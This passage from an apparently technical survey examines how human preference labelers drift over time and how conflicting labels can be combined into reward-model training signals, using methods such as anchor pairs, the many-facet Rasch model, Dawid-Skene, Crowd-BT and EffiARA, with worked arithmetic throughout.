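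The rule doesn't explain why this person chose as they did. Someone who guessed would pick the favored response in 4 or fewer of 20 pairs only about once in 170 attempts. The person may have followed a shortcut, such as always taking the shorter response, or may have had a different taste. Repeated pairs would have ruled out guessing, but only asking the person for their reasons could distinguish a shortcut from a different taste.

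### How many repeats a check needs

Suppose a labeler repeats 80 of 100 earlier choices in the first month and 70 of 100 in the third. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.061

so the fall of 0.10 is only about 1.6 standard errors. A labeler who hadn't changed at all would show a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten. The table gives the size of check that different falls require, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms (author's own arithmetic).

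| True change in self-agreement | Size with 100 repeats per period | Repeats per period to detect it four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 0.8 standard errors | About 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | 1.6 standard errors | About 290 |
| 80% to 60% | 3.2 standard errors | About 80 |

A developer who tests 40 labelers separately should also expect two false alarms per round even if nobody has changed.

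These figures are for labelers who become more erratic. For drift, the direction of a labeler's switches is more useful. Suppose she judges 100 pairs in the first month and the same 100 in the third, and reverses 30 choices. If her standards haven't changed, she should switch to the longer response about as often as to the shorter one. If she switches to the longer response 22 times and to the shorter one 8 times, the difference is 14, which is 2.6 times the standard error of √30 (about 5.5). So 100 repeats can be enough to establish drift in one direction, even though they can't establish a ten-point fall in self-agreement.

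A labeler who remembers her earlier answers makes fewer switches of both kinds, so memory can hide drift in this test but can't create a false sign of it. The test's weakness is that the developer has to think to check length, or whatever else changed, and each extra feature tested adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Circles as a partial substitute

Instead of repeating pairs, a developer can look for the circles that Amidei proposed, in which a labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she picks the better response with probability p in each of the three pairs, the chance of a circle is

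p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

The expected rate of circles is half the rate at which she would contradict herself on a repeat, so if she agrees with herself 80% of the time, 10% of triples would contain a circle. In practice there are fewer, because the best and worst of three responses are usually easy to tell apart.

Amidei rejects the measure for labelers who can't choose a tie, but the calculation suggests that it is weak but not useless there. If self-agreement fell from 80% to 70%, the share of triples that form circles would rise from 10% to 15%. With 100 triples in each period, that increase is only 1.1 standard errors. The measure's advantage is that every label in a triple covers a new pair.

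Circles can't replace repeats for detecting drift. A labeler who firmly prefers long responses in March and short ones in June may produce no circles in either month. To catch the change, a developer would have to spread the three comparisons that could form a circle over several weeks, and even then couldn't tell whether a circle came from drift or from random inconsistency.

Amidei also suggests using transitivity to collect fewer labels. Once a labeler has proved consistent on a sample, if she prefers A to B and B to C, software could infer that she prefers A to C and skip that comparison. But the skipped comparisons are the ones that would reveal circular preferences if she later became careless.

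### Drifting labelers or changing responses

Developers often collect each batch of labels on responses from a newer model. Suppose labelers pick the longer response in 62% of pairs in the first batch but 50% in the sixth. The labelers may have grown tired of long answers, or the newer model may pad its long answers with repetition.

Anchors, which are old pairs repeated in later batches, can separate changes in the labelers from changes in the responses. The developer mixes pairs from the first batch into the sixth, and the same labelers now pick the longer response in 54% of them, down from 62%. The pairs are identical, so this fall comes from the labelers. The remaining 4 points are the difference between old and new pairs judged in the same week, so they come from the responses.

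Agreement between labelers needs the same check, because people agree less often when two responses are alike. If a new model writes responses that are more alike, agreement can fall even though the labelers haven't changed.

Anchor pairs become less useful as labelers begin to recognize them. Old anchors may also lack the errors that a new model makes, so they can't show whether labelers have changed how they judge those errors. Replacing a few anchors in each batch helps with both problems, as long as consecutive batches share enough anchors to compare.

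### Two reviewers of an AI interviewer

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, describes a project in which a change of reviewers hid an improvement. The data are ratings, not preference labels. Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent and scored nine areas, such as latency and audio quality. Reviewer A worked on every batch from March to August. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and took about half of each batch from then on.

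Reviewer B scored recordings 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did in the same batches, and B's share of the recordings grew, so the raw average stayed almost flat over the whole period. When Zhang and Esposito subtracted the difference between reviewers and smoothed the results, the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the shift toward reviewer B lowered the raw average by 0.34.

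The difference between the reviewers varied by criterion. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. The two agreed closely on whether the video froze, which reviewers record as an event instead of judging by degree. B was more lenient on critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings against A's 5.0%. These differences matter for preference labels because strictness about latency doesn't cancel out when a reviewer chooses between a slow response and a fast one.

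The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, which the data don't quite support. In the nine batches that both reviewers scored, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015). Zhang and Esposito consider the assumption good enough for a trend over months because the gap didn't steadily widen or narrow. But its range of 0.37 is large compared with a rise of 0.53, though part of that variation is sampling error.

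As a check, Zhang and Esposito calculated the trend from reviewer A's scores alone and found a similar rise, 0.124 standard deviations per month compared with 0.102 with the adjustment. This removes the effect of reviewer B's arrival, but A's scores would also have risen if she had slowly become more lenient, and there was no second reviewer to compare her with until 21 May. Even after that date, as Zhang and Esposito acknowledge, a shared change in how A and B scored would look like a change in the agent.

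The interviews also changed, with the share for software jobs rising from 17% to 27% between March and May. The best evidence that the agent really improved comes from support tickets rather than the reviews. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% per month relative to tickets about other technical problems. Having the reviewers rescore some March recordings in August would have directly tested whether their standards had changed.

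Zhang and Esposito recommend that two reviewers score a fraction of every batch and that at least one person work on all the batches. For preference labels, this overlap shows whether labelers differ within a batch, but detecting a shift they all share requires repeats and anchors.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational researchers have long used the many-facet Rasch model to separate the severity of examiners from the quality of essays. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hate speech. For AI responses, the same formula reads

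log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

Here θ(n) is the quality of response n, δ(i) is how hard it is to score well on criterion i, α(j) is the severity of labeler j, and τ(k) is the extra difficulty of getting score k instead of the one below. Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0.5 and τ is 0. When choosing between score k and the one below, a labeler with severity 0 has log-odds of 1 and gives score k 73% of the time, while a labeler with severity 1 gives it 50% of the time.

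To estimate how severe each labeler is, a developer needs labelers to rate some of the same responses, or to be linked through colleagues who share responses with each of them. If one group rates only model X and another only model Y, low scores for X could come from a harsh group or a bad model.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to OpenAI's summarization data, using the ratings that 15 trained people gave to summaries of news articles rather than the project's preference labels. They let the thresholds τ differ between raters, so they could also identify people who avoid the ends of the scale. One rater stood out as both severe and reluctant to use the ends.

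Among the AI systems, a model called T5 had the highest raw average score for its summaries. After the scores were adjusted for rater severity, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and above the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored one of these two models, which lowered its raw average.

The new ranking is less secure than the finding that raters differ. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources of summaries because they couldn't estimate a joint version, and separate fits don't automatically put the sources on a common scale. Only 371 summaries had ratings from at least two people, and they call their results a proof of concept.

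### Severity that changes over time

The formula above has no term for time, so it can't show a rater growing stricter or milder. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity α(j, t) for each period, such as a day, and links it to the previous one:

α(j, t) ~ Normal(α(j, t − 1), σ(j))

The model treats rater j's severity each day as the previous day's severity plus a random change of typical size σ(j), which is near 0 for a steady rater and larger for one who drifts. If a rater has few scores on Wednesday, the model can also use those from Tuesday and Thursday to estimate Wednesday's severity.

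Uto compared this model with one that treats each period as unrelated to the others. In simulations where every rater scored every essay, linking the periods reduced the typical error in estimated severity from 0.244 to 0.165, on a scale where raters' initial severities have a standard deviation of 1. With only two raters per essay, the error fell from 0.401 to 0.277. Uto generated the data from the linked model, so the comparison favors it.

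With so little data, the estimates also depend on how common the analyst expects drift to be. In one simulation, strongly assuming that raters were stable smoothed out real changes, while assuming it only weakly made stable raters appear to drift.

Uto then ran a test with real raters that a labeling project could copy. Ten people graded 134 essays over four days, each person in a different random order, so that essay quality would not differ systematically between days. Uto asked other raters to drift on purpose, for example by growing stricter every day. A developer could ask a few labelers to change their standards on a set date and see whether its checks detect the change.

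A developer who collects responses from a newer model each week has to rely on anchors, because the new responses don't exist in the first week and so can't be randomized in this way. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar when they placed nine language models on a scale set by people. They fixed the comments' scores at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how severe each model was. A developer could fix its anchors' scores in the same way and estimate how far labelers have drifted since.

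Severity can also vary without a trend. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls constant severity too strict an assumption and describes a version of the model in which severity fluctuates at random. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* adds the influence of the item a rater has just judged and allows the rater's ability to tell good items from bad ones to change over the sequence.

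### What carries over to choices

Because overall severity cancels in a comparison, the term that Uto's model was built to estimate has no effect on preference labels. Other changes do carry over, and a developer could add them to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(labeler picks A) = σ(a × [r(A) − r(B)] + b × [length(A) − length(B)] + c × side)

Here σ is again the logistic function, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores that all labelers share. The labeler's ability to tell the responses apart is measured by a, her personal taste for length by b, and her habit of favoring the left by c. The variable "side" is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Each labeler would have her own a, b and c, which could change a little from week to week, as severity does in Uto's model.

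Suppose A scores one point higher than B and is one unit longer. With a at 1 and the other two parameters at 0, the labeler picks A 73% of the time. This drops to 62% if she grows tired and a falls to 0.5, or if she comes to dislike length and b falls to −0.5. Pairs where the better response is one unit shorter can distinguish the two explanations, because the tired labeler still picks the better response 62% of the time, while the labeler who dislikes length picks it 82% of the time.

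This formula is only a sketch, and it has the same problem with changing material. If all labelers start to dislike long responses in the same week, the fit can give the long responses in that week's batch lower scores instead of attributing the change to the labelers. Anchor pairs with fixed scores would prevent this.

### Labelers whose accuracy changes

Another group of models estimates how often each worker is right. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes one that goes through the tasks in order. After estimating the true answer to each task, it updates its estimate of each worker's accuracy. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) mentions an earlier method that estimates accuracy at each step and uses the estimates to decide whom to ask next.

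A model that estimates a labeler's accuracy reacts more slowly to drift when it gives more weight to old answers. If a labeler gets 900 of her first 1,000 answers right and 60 of the next 100, her overall accuracy is still 87%, although her recent accuracy is 60%. Counting only recent answers reveals the change sooner but makes the estimate noisier.

For preference labels, the bigger problem is that these models need a true answer. A labeler with unusual taste looks inaccurate, and if most of the pool drifts, the estimated truth drifts with it. The few labelers who kept to the original standard would then appear to be getting worse. Before a developer gives less weight to labelers who seem to be declining, it should check their answers on anchors from the first batch.

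### Retraining, pauses and relabeling

The right response depends on what has changed.

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement falls late in the day and recovers overnight | Fatigue | Pause, and relabel pairs from the end of long sessions |
| One labeler's switches go in one direction, against the instructions | She reads the instructions differently now | Retrain her, and relabel her work since the last good check |
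| Most labelers switch in the same direction | A shared change of standards | Decide which standard is better, and relabel the batches that used the other |
| Answers to anchors are steady, but new pairs get different results | New responses | Leave the labelers alone |

In the third case, the early batches may need relabeling. If labelers have learned to check facts, retraining them to match their early labels would undo the improvement.

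There is little direct evidence that breaks or session limits improve preference labels. The decline that Beck and colleagues found over 50 tweets supports shorter sessions if fatigue caused it. If labelers had instead become used to offensive language, a short break might not help. Shorter sessions could also have a drawback, since Mathur and colleagues found that the previous item influenced workers' ratings most early in the task. A developer could test session length on its own project by randomly assigning labelers to long or short sessions and comparing their self-agreement on repeats. It would again need about 290 repeats in each group to detect a ten-point difference reliably.

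The clearest numbers on recalibration come from AI judges rather than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays and compared versions of the same or related models. A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of five changes in severity between versions, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100. One new version made the essays look 133 points worse on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating against human scores almost eliminated that false decline but didn't remove the judges' disagreements over particular essays.

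A developer would learn much less from twenty anchors about a human labeler who chooses between two responses, because a choice carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If she picks the longer response in 70% of 20 pairs, the standard error of that rate is about 10 percentage points. She may also remember the pairs. And the developer can't correct for drift by subtracting a constant, because she doesn't give scores.

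Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest using each rater's estimates to decide who needs retraining, for example by flagging the most extreme 5% on each measure. But this rule flags the same share of people whether the pool is good or bad. A fixed limit, such as a certain number of one-sided switches on the anchors, avoids that problem. After retraining, the developer should test labelers on anchors that the trainer didn't discuss, because otherwise they may repeat the trainer's answers.

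### The cost of repeats

Each repeated comparison uses a label that could have covered a new pair. How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants to monitor the pool as a whole or each labeler.

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 labels from 40 people over six periods and wants to detect a fall in self-agreement from 80% to 70%. Checking the pool as a whole would take 290 repeats per period, or 1,740 in total, about 3.5% of the labels. In practice it would take somewhat more, because several repeats from one person are less informative than the same number from different people. Checking every labeler to the same standard would take 290 × 40 × 6 = 69,600 repeats, more than all the labels the developer bought. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human preference, those repeats would cost about $70,000 to $700,000 or more.

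It makes sense to spread a few repeats across the whole pool of labelers and add more for those whose timestamps or answers to anchor items look unusual. Repeats also have some value for training, because a second answer from the same labeler reduces the random error on that pair, though it adds less than an answer from someone with different tastes.

Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to evaluate a system that drifts, and the same reasoning applies to labelers. When sampling error is small compared with the drift between checks, the best interval is approximately

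h = √(2c / (κq))

where c is the cost of a check, κ is the cost of relying on an outdated estimate, and q is the variance that drift adds each week. If q is four times as large, the developer should check twice as often. It won't know q at the start, so it could put anchors in every batch for the first month or two and space them out if the answers hold steady.

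## Combining conflicting labels into one training signal

Labelers will disagree on some pairs even if their standards never change, so the developer has to decide what the reward model should learn from those disagreements. Suppose five labelers compare responses A and B, and three of them pick A. The table lists five common ways to use their labels. The last column shows how much higher a reward model would score A than B if it were fitted to this pair alone.

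| Method | Assumption about the disagreement | Training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One response is better, and the two people who picked B made a mistake | One win for A | Grows without limit |
| Keep every label | All five opinions are equally informative | Three wins for A, two for B | 0.41 |
| Soft target | All five are equally informative, but a pair shouldn't count for more because more people labeled it | One example with a target of 60% | 0.41 |
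| Drop the pair | A split vote contains nothing worth learning | None | None |
| Weight the labelers | Some labelers are more reliable, and the developer can tell which | For example, B's two votes count double | −0.29 |

### Majority votes and soft targets

Majority voting turns a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote into the same training example, although the 5–0 vote is much stronger evidence. If every labeler independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a 5–0 vote for response A makes it 98.6% likely that A is better. A 3–2 vote for A makes it only 70% likely, the same as a single vote for A, because the other four votes cancel out.

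A soft target keeps the split. The loss for this pair is

loss = −0.6 log σ(gap) − 0.4 log σ(−gap)

and it is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance of A. Keeping all five labels gives exactly five times this loss, so the best gap is the same but the pair has five times the influence on the reward model. That matters if a developer sends only its hardest pairs to five people and the rest to one.

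If the target is the share of people who prefer A, the two votes for B need not be errors. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) also allows this reading. But five votes give only a very rough estimate of that share. If 3 of 5 people pick A, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

A single labeler can also supply a soft target by saying how sure she is. In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024), Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues had six students judge whether social media posts repeated known misinformation and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. With two possible labels, a confidence of 5 became a target of 100% for the chosen label, 3 became 75% and 1 became 50%.

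Training on these targets instead of plain labels hardly changed how well two language models classified posts. Their scores fell from 0.699 to 0.691 and from 0.738 to 0.730, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the models' confidence matched their accuracy better. The average mismatch fell from 0.151 to 0.071 for one model and from 0.116 to 0.093 for the other. A reward model might benefit in the same way, since the size of its score gaps affects later training.

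### Dawid-Skene

To weight labelers, a developer needs to know how reliable each one is, usually without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where doctors' entries can conflict and nobody knows the true one. An online manual for one implementation, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes two alternating steps. For preference labels, the whole procedure would be:

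1. Start with the vote shares, so that A has a 60% chance of being the better response.
2. Estimate each labeler's error rates: how often she picks the left response when the left one is better, and how often when the right one is. Weight each pair by its current probabilities.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that A is better, and do the same for every other pair.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

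Suppose the three people who picked A are right 60% of the time and the two who picked B are right 90% of the time. The odds that A is better are then (0.6/0.4)³ × (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.04. The method therefore gives B a 96% chance of being better, even though most of the labelers picked A.

This is an improvement if the three really are careless, but the method goes wrong when labelers differ in taste. Suppose every pair contains a long and a short response of equal quality, and three labelers always pick the long one while two always pick the short one. Neither choice is a mistake, but in the first round the method estimates that the majority is right 60% of the time and the minority 40%. It treats a vote from someone who is usually wrong as evidence for the opposite answer, so the two votes for the short response now count in favor of the long one. The odds for the long response become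 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. One round later they are about 25,000 to 1 (author's own arithmetic), so a 60–40 difference in taste produces a nearly certain label.

In a more realistic case, the five labelers agree on 80% of pairs, and on the rest the majority prefers the longer response while the minority prefers the shorter one. The minority's estimated accuracy is then fairly high, about 80%, but the combined labels still don't reflect its preference.

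### Crowd-BT

Dawid-Skene assumes that every pair has a true winner. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead add labeler reliability to the Bradley-Terry model, so that close pairs can remain close. They call their method Crowd-BT. The probability that labeler k picks A is

P(k picks A) = η(k) × σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η(k)) × σ(s(B) − s(A))

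where s is a response's score and η(k) is the chance that the labeler agrees with the true preference. This is the earlier formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate of 1 − η(k) for each person. If A's score is one point higher, a labeler with η = 1 picks it 73% of the time, one with η = 0.9 picks it 68% of the time and one with η = 0.1 only 32% of the time.

If a labeler's η is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so that labeler's choices have no effect on the scores. Chen and colleagues call these labelers spammers. They describe labelers with η near 0 as malicious or poorly informed, and their model reverses those labelers' choices.

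The fitting procedure first sets η to 1 for every labeler and finds the scores that best explain the choices. It then holds those scores fixed, finds the best η for each labeler, and keeps alternating between the two steps. It also adds an imaginary item that beats every real item once and loses to each once, which prevents the scores from growing without limit.

Crowd-BT can explain the choices of the labelers who split over length almost perfectly by giving long responses much higher scores, the majority η = 1 and the minority η = 0. More labels from the same people would only strengthen this explanation. The choices fit equally well if short responses have the higher scores, the majority has η = 0 and the minority has η = 1, because reversing all the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the formula unchanged. The method settles on the majority's preference only because its starting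 values treat every labeler as reliable. When many labelers may be unreliable, Chen and colleagues suggest starting from each labeler's accuracy on pairs with known answers, but questions of taste have no such answers.

Newer versions often use reliability to scale the score gap instead. In one variant in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each labeler has a parameter that is 1 for an ideal labeler and 0 for someone who labels at random. If the parameter can't fall below 0, a consistent dissenter gets a 0, so the model discards her choices instead of reversing them. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with several models that similarly reduce the influence of noisy labelers.

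Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that Crowd-BT also mistakes a worker who often picks the left response for a random one, and so discards her good answers too. Their model assumes that each worker sometimes judges the items and sometimes reacts to irrelevant features, such as position or background design, and it estimates how often she does each. They also note that people with minority preferences are neither spammers nor malicious. However, the developer has to choose which features count as irrelevant, and including length would remove a preference about length that some users may share.

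All these methods rank items that appear in many comparisons, but a response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one. A developer could replace each item's separate score with a reward model's output and learn each labeler's η together with the reward model. The reward model would then learn the majority's preferences from thousands of pairs, and η would measure how closely each labeler shares them.

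### Weighting by self-agreement

Repeated labels can separate a dissenter from someone who answers at random. Cook and colleagues' method, EffiARA, uses both kinds of agreement:

reliability = λ × self-agreement + (1 − λ) × average agreement with other labelers

where λ is between 0 and 1. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and rescaled the results to average 1. The calculation can also run in rounds, giving more weight each time to agreement with reliable colleagues.

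Suppose most labelers pick the more popular response in 90% of pairs. An erratic labeler chooses at random, with a 60% chance of picking it each time. A dissenter also picks it in 60% of pairs, but she prefers the other response in the remaining 40% and never contradicts herself. The last column is the average of both kinds of agreement, each rescaled to correct for chance so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1 (author's own arithmetic).

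| Labeler | Agreement with typical labelers | Self-agreement | Reliability with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 82% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Dissenter | 58% | 100% | 0.58 |
| Erratic | 58% | 52% | 0.10 |

A developer who looked only at agreement with others would treat the dissenter and the erratic labeler alike, and Crowd-BT would give both an η of about 0.6. EffiARA gives the dissenter almost as much weight as a typical labeler. The developer should still ask her why she disagrees, because someone who consistently misreads the instructions gets the same high score. If she has different taste, she will be outvoted even at full weight whenever the developer combines the labels into one score.

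Two of Cook and colleagues' six students resembled this example. One agreed least with the others (0.89) but most with their own labels from two weeks earlier (1.16), and the other did the reverse (1.12 and 0.82). Combining both measures gave them weights of 1.04 and 0.96.

With these combined weights and soft labels, one model's classification score rose from 0.691 to 0.740. The researchers report a statistically significant gain over the plain-label version for this model, but not for the second. It is hard to see how weights that stay within about 4% of their average could produce such a large gain. The scores also varied by about 0.06 between test runs, and the significance test compared the best of several settings with the baseline. Using both kinds of agreement seems reasonable, but these results are weak evidence for it.

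*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project in which replacing one labeler who had a low reliability score raised agreement between labelers (alpha) from 0.396 to 0.465. Replacing a labeler who merely disagreed with the others would also raise alpha, so the increase doesn't prove that the labels got better.

### Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses

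If a developer can't estimate each labeler's reliability, it can assume one error rate for everyone. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the chosen response with a slightly lower one, such as 90%. Its loss is

−(1 − e) log σ(gap) − e log σ(−gap)

with e = 0.1. A noise-corrected loss instead includes the chance of an error in the model's prediction:

−log [(1 − e) σ(gap) + e σ(−gap)]

Correction is Crowd-BT with the same η for every labeler. Smoothing and correction change the reward gap between two responses in opposite directions. With a 60% vote for A, an ordinary reward model learns a gap of 0.41. Smoothing at e = 0.1 lowers it to 0.32, because it adds uncertainty to the labels. Correction at the same e raises it to 0.51, because it assumes that labeling errors made the preference look weaker than it is.

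They also differ in how strongly a surprising label pushes the gap toward the chosen response. The table shows the push from one label, depending on the gap the model has already learned (author's own arithmetic).

| Current gap in the chosen response's favor | Ordinary loss | Smoothed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

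In the first row, the model assigns a high probability to labelers choosing the response that this label rejects. The corrected loss treats the label as a probable mistake and gives it little weight, which reduces the effect of misclicks but also suppresses uncommon tastes.

The correction works only if the error rate is the same for every pair. Bugakova and colleagues observe that many earlier models for noisy comparisons assumed that errors don't depend on the task. In the earlier example, unequal flip rates turned a true preference of 90% into a recorded share of 66% for the confusing pair, and 75% into 72.5% for the easy one. Correcting both with the average error rate of 17.5% gives 75% and 85%. The order is still wrong, and the estimate for the easy pair is further from the true value than the recorded share was.

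Error rates that change over time cause a similar problem. Suppose 80% of labelers always prefer the first of two responses, but the error rate rises from 5% early in the project to 35% later on. Correcting all the labels using the average error rate of 20% gives an estimated preference of 95% from the early labels and 65% from the late ones. If the later batches contain a newer model's responses, the reward model will learn smaller reward differences among those responses.

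### Filtering by agreement or strength

Dropping pairs that labelers disagree on removes some errors, but it also makes the remaining labels look too certain. Suppose each labeler picks the better response 80% of the time on every pair. Five of them will be unanimous on 33% of pairs, and the better response will win 99.9% of those. A reward model trained on the unanimous pairs would learn a reward gap of 6.9 between the two responses instead of 1.4. Dropping inconsistent labelers can also change the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harmful prompts flipped.

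Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter pairs that have only one label each. They train a first reward model on all the pairs, drop those with the smallest score gaps and train a second model on the rest. They argue that a single label poorly approximates the true split when people are divided. According to their formula, the expected error grows with (1 − p)², where p is the share of people who prefer the more popular response. That term is 64 times as large for a 60–40 pair as for a 95–5 pair.

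They report better reward models and language models in tests with three open models, even though filtering left less data. Their "calibrated accuracy" measure can mislead, because they calculate it from the sizes of the model's score gaps, and training on clear pairs can widen those gaps without making the ranking more accurate. Their formula also ignores what a reward model can learn only from close pairs. In Wu's experiment, reversing the labels on close pairs did far more damage than reversing those on clear pairs, which suggests that correctly labeled close pairs are especially valuable.

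Developers can also keep the weak preferences and give them less influence. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask whether the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D. During training, the reward gap for the stronger preference has to exceed the gap for the weaker one. The researchers consider this comparison easier to make reliably than a rating of strength.

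Applying the method to direct preference optimization (DPO) involved a trade-off between accuracy and response quality. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on test pairs was about 8 percentage points above the nearest alternative. This gain came mostly from weak preferences, and the model did worse on strong ones. When strong preferences appeared more often, accuracy was lower but the model wrote better responses. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore pick the wrong method. The preference strengths in this experiment came from AI evaluators' scores, so it doesn't show how well people answer the new question.

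### More labels per pair or more pairs

A reward model doesn't need a precise split for each pair, because it also learns from similar pairs. Lin and colleagues calculate that when a pair's true split is between 30–70 and 70–30, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on how certain the developer wants to be, and they consider that unaffordable.

If labelers make only random errors, a labeling budget is usually better spent on new pairs than on repeated labels for the same pair. Suppose each labeler is right 70% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, but for learning which response is better on average, that combined label is worth only about two labels on separate pairs (author's own arithmetic). New pairs also cover new prompts and responses. Repeated labels are worthwhile when the developer wants to know which labelers are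 unreliable or where people differ.

Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A developer needs repeated labels to spot poor labelers, but collecting too many means labeling too few different pairs. Their software chooses the next pair and the person to label it, and it reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the total labeling cost. However, they were ranking a fixed set of items, so each label helped place items that appeared in many other comparisons.

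EffiARA includes a formula for planning a mix:

number of different items = total labels / [2d + (1 + r)(1 − d)]

Let d be the share of items that two people label, and r the share of the other items that the same person labels twice. Cook and colleagues set d to one third and r to one half, so their budget of 3,600 labels covered 2,160 items. With those settings, a developer with a budget of 50,000 preference labels could cover 30,000 different pairs. With d at 10% and r at 5%, the same budget would cover about 43,700 pairs and still include some repeat labels from a second person and some from the same person.

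Experiments on data quality are more useful for choosing which pairs to collect than for deciding how many people should label each. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a starting set barely improved performance. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 pairs that people and AI systems had curated together, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Curation changed both the selection of pairs and their labels, so the result doesn't show that adding a second label to a pair helps more than adding a new pair.

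*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends using scarce human effort differently, by having people pick the best of several responses and using the winner in the training comparison. Finding the best of N responses in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, so a choice among eight responses requires seven judgments. The paper gives an upper limit of log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, which would be three for eight responses, but that is the number of rounds in the tournament.

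### AI judges as substitutes

An AI judge can label a pair five times for less than the price of one human label, and it often gives the same answer every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small language models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their scores with the average from nine people.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error |
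|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a program that gave every response a 70 would be perfectly consistent. Both judges also scored responses too high, by 23 and 10 points on average. A constant error would cancel out when a judge compares two responses, but the weak correlations mean the judges often ranked responses differently from people.

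The size of the mismatch may not apply to current preference labeling. The judges were small, and the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. The nine people also agreed unusually closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. People would agree much less about two competent responses, and a judge can't match all of them when they disagree.

Yan and colleagues found a smaller gap between AI and human labelers. A system of several AI labelers matched domain experts about 64% of the time, compared with 70% for the human labelers.

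Repeating the same question can also miss contradictions between answers to different questions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between two. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, its answer to the second question should imply that a $50 price difference makes them equally attractive. The models' answers broke this rule by large amounts. Averaging repeated answers removed the random variation but not the contradictions, so no single set of values could reproduce the answers. The study did not test choices between AI responses,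 though a reward model relies on similar consistency when it gives each response one score.

Adding an AI judge to a pool of human labelers could therefore distort a weighting scheme like EffiARA. With λ = 0.5, a judge that always labels the same pair the same way gets half of the maximum score for that consistency alone. Developers can avoid this by basing the judge's weight on its agreement with new human labels for the same kinds of pairs, and by checking that agreement separately for groups of labelers with different tastes.

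## Reward models that preserve disagreement

Majority votes, soft targets and labeler weights all reduce disagreement to one score per response. A reward model can keep more information about the disagreement in three ways.

| Design | Input | Output | Loss for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Prompt and response | An average score and a spread | −log of the probability that the chosen response draws the higher score |
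| Group rewards | Prompt, response and group | One score per group | The Bradley-Terry loss, using only that group's labels |
| Individual rewards | Prompt, response and other choices by the same labeler | A score for that labeler | The Bradley-Terry loss, often with a penalty that limits how far people's rewards differ |

### A distribution of scores for each response

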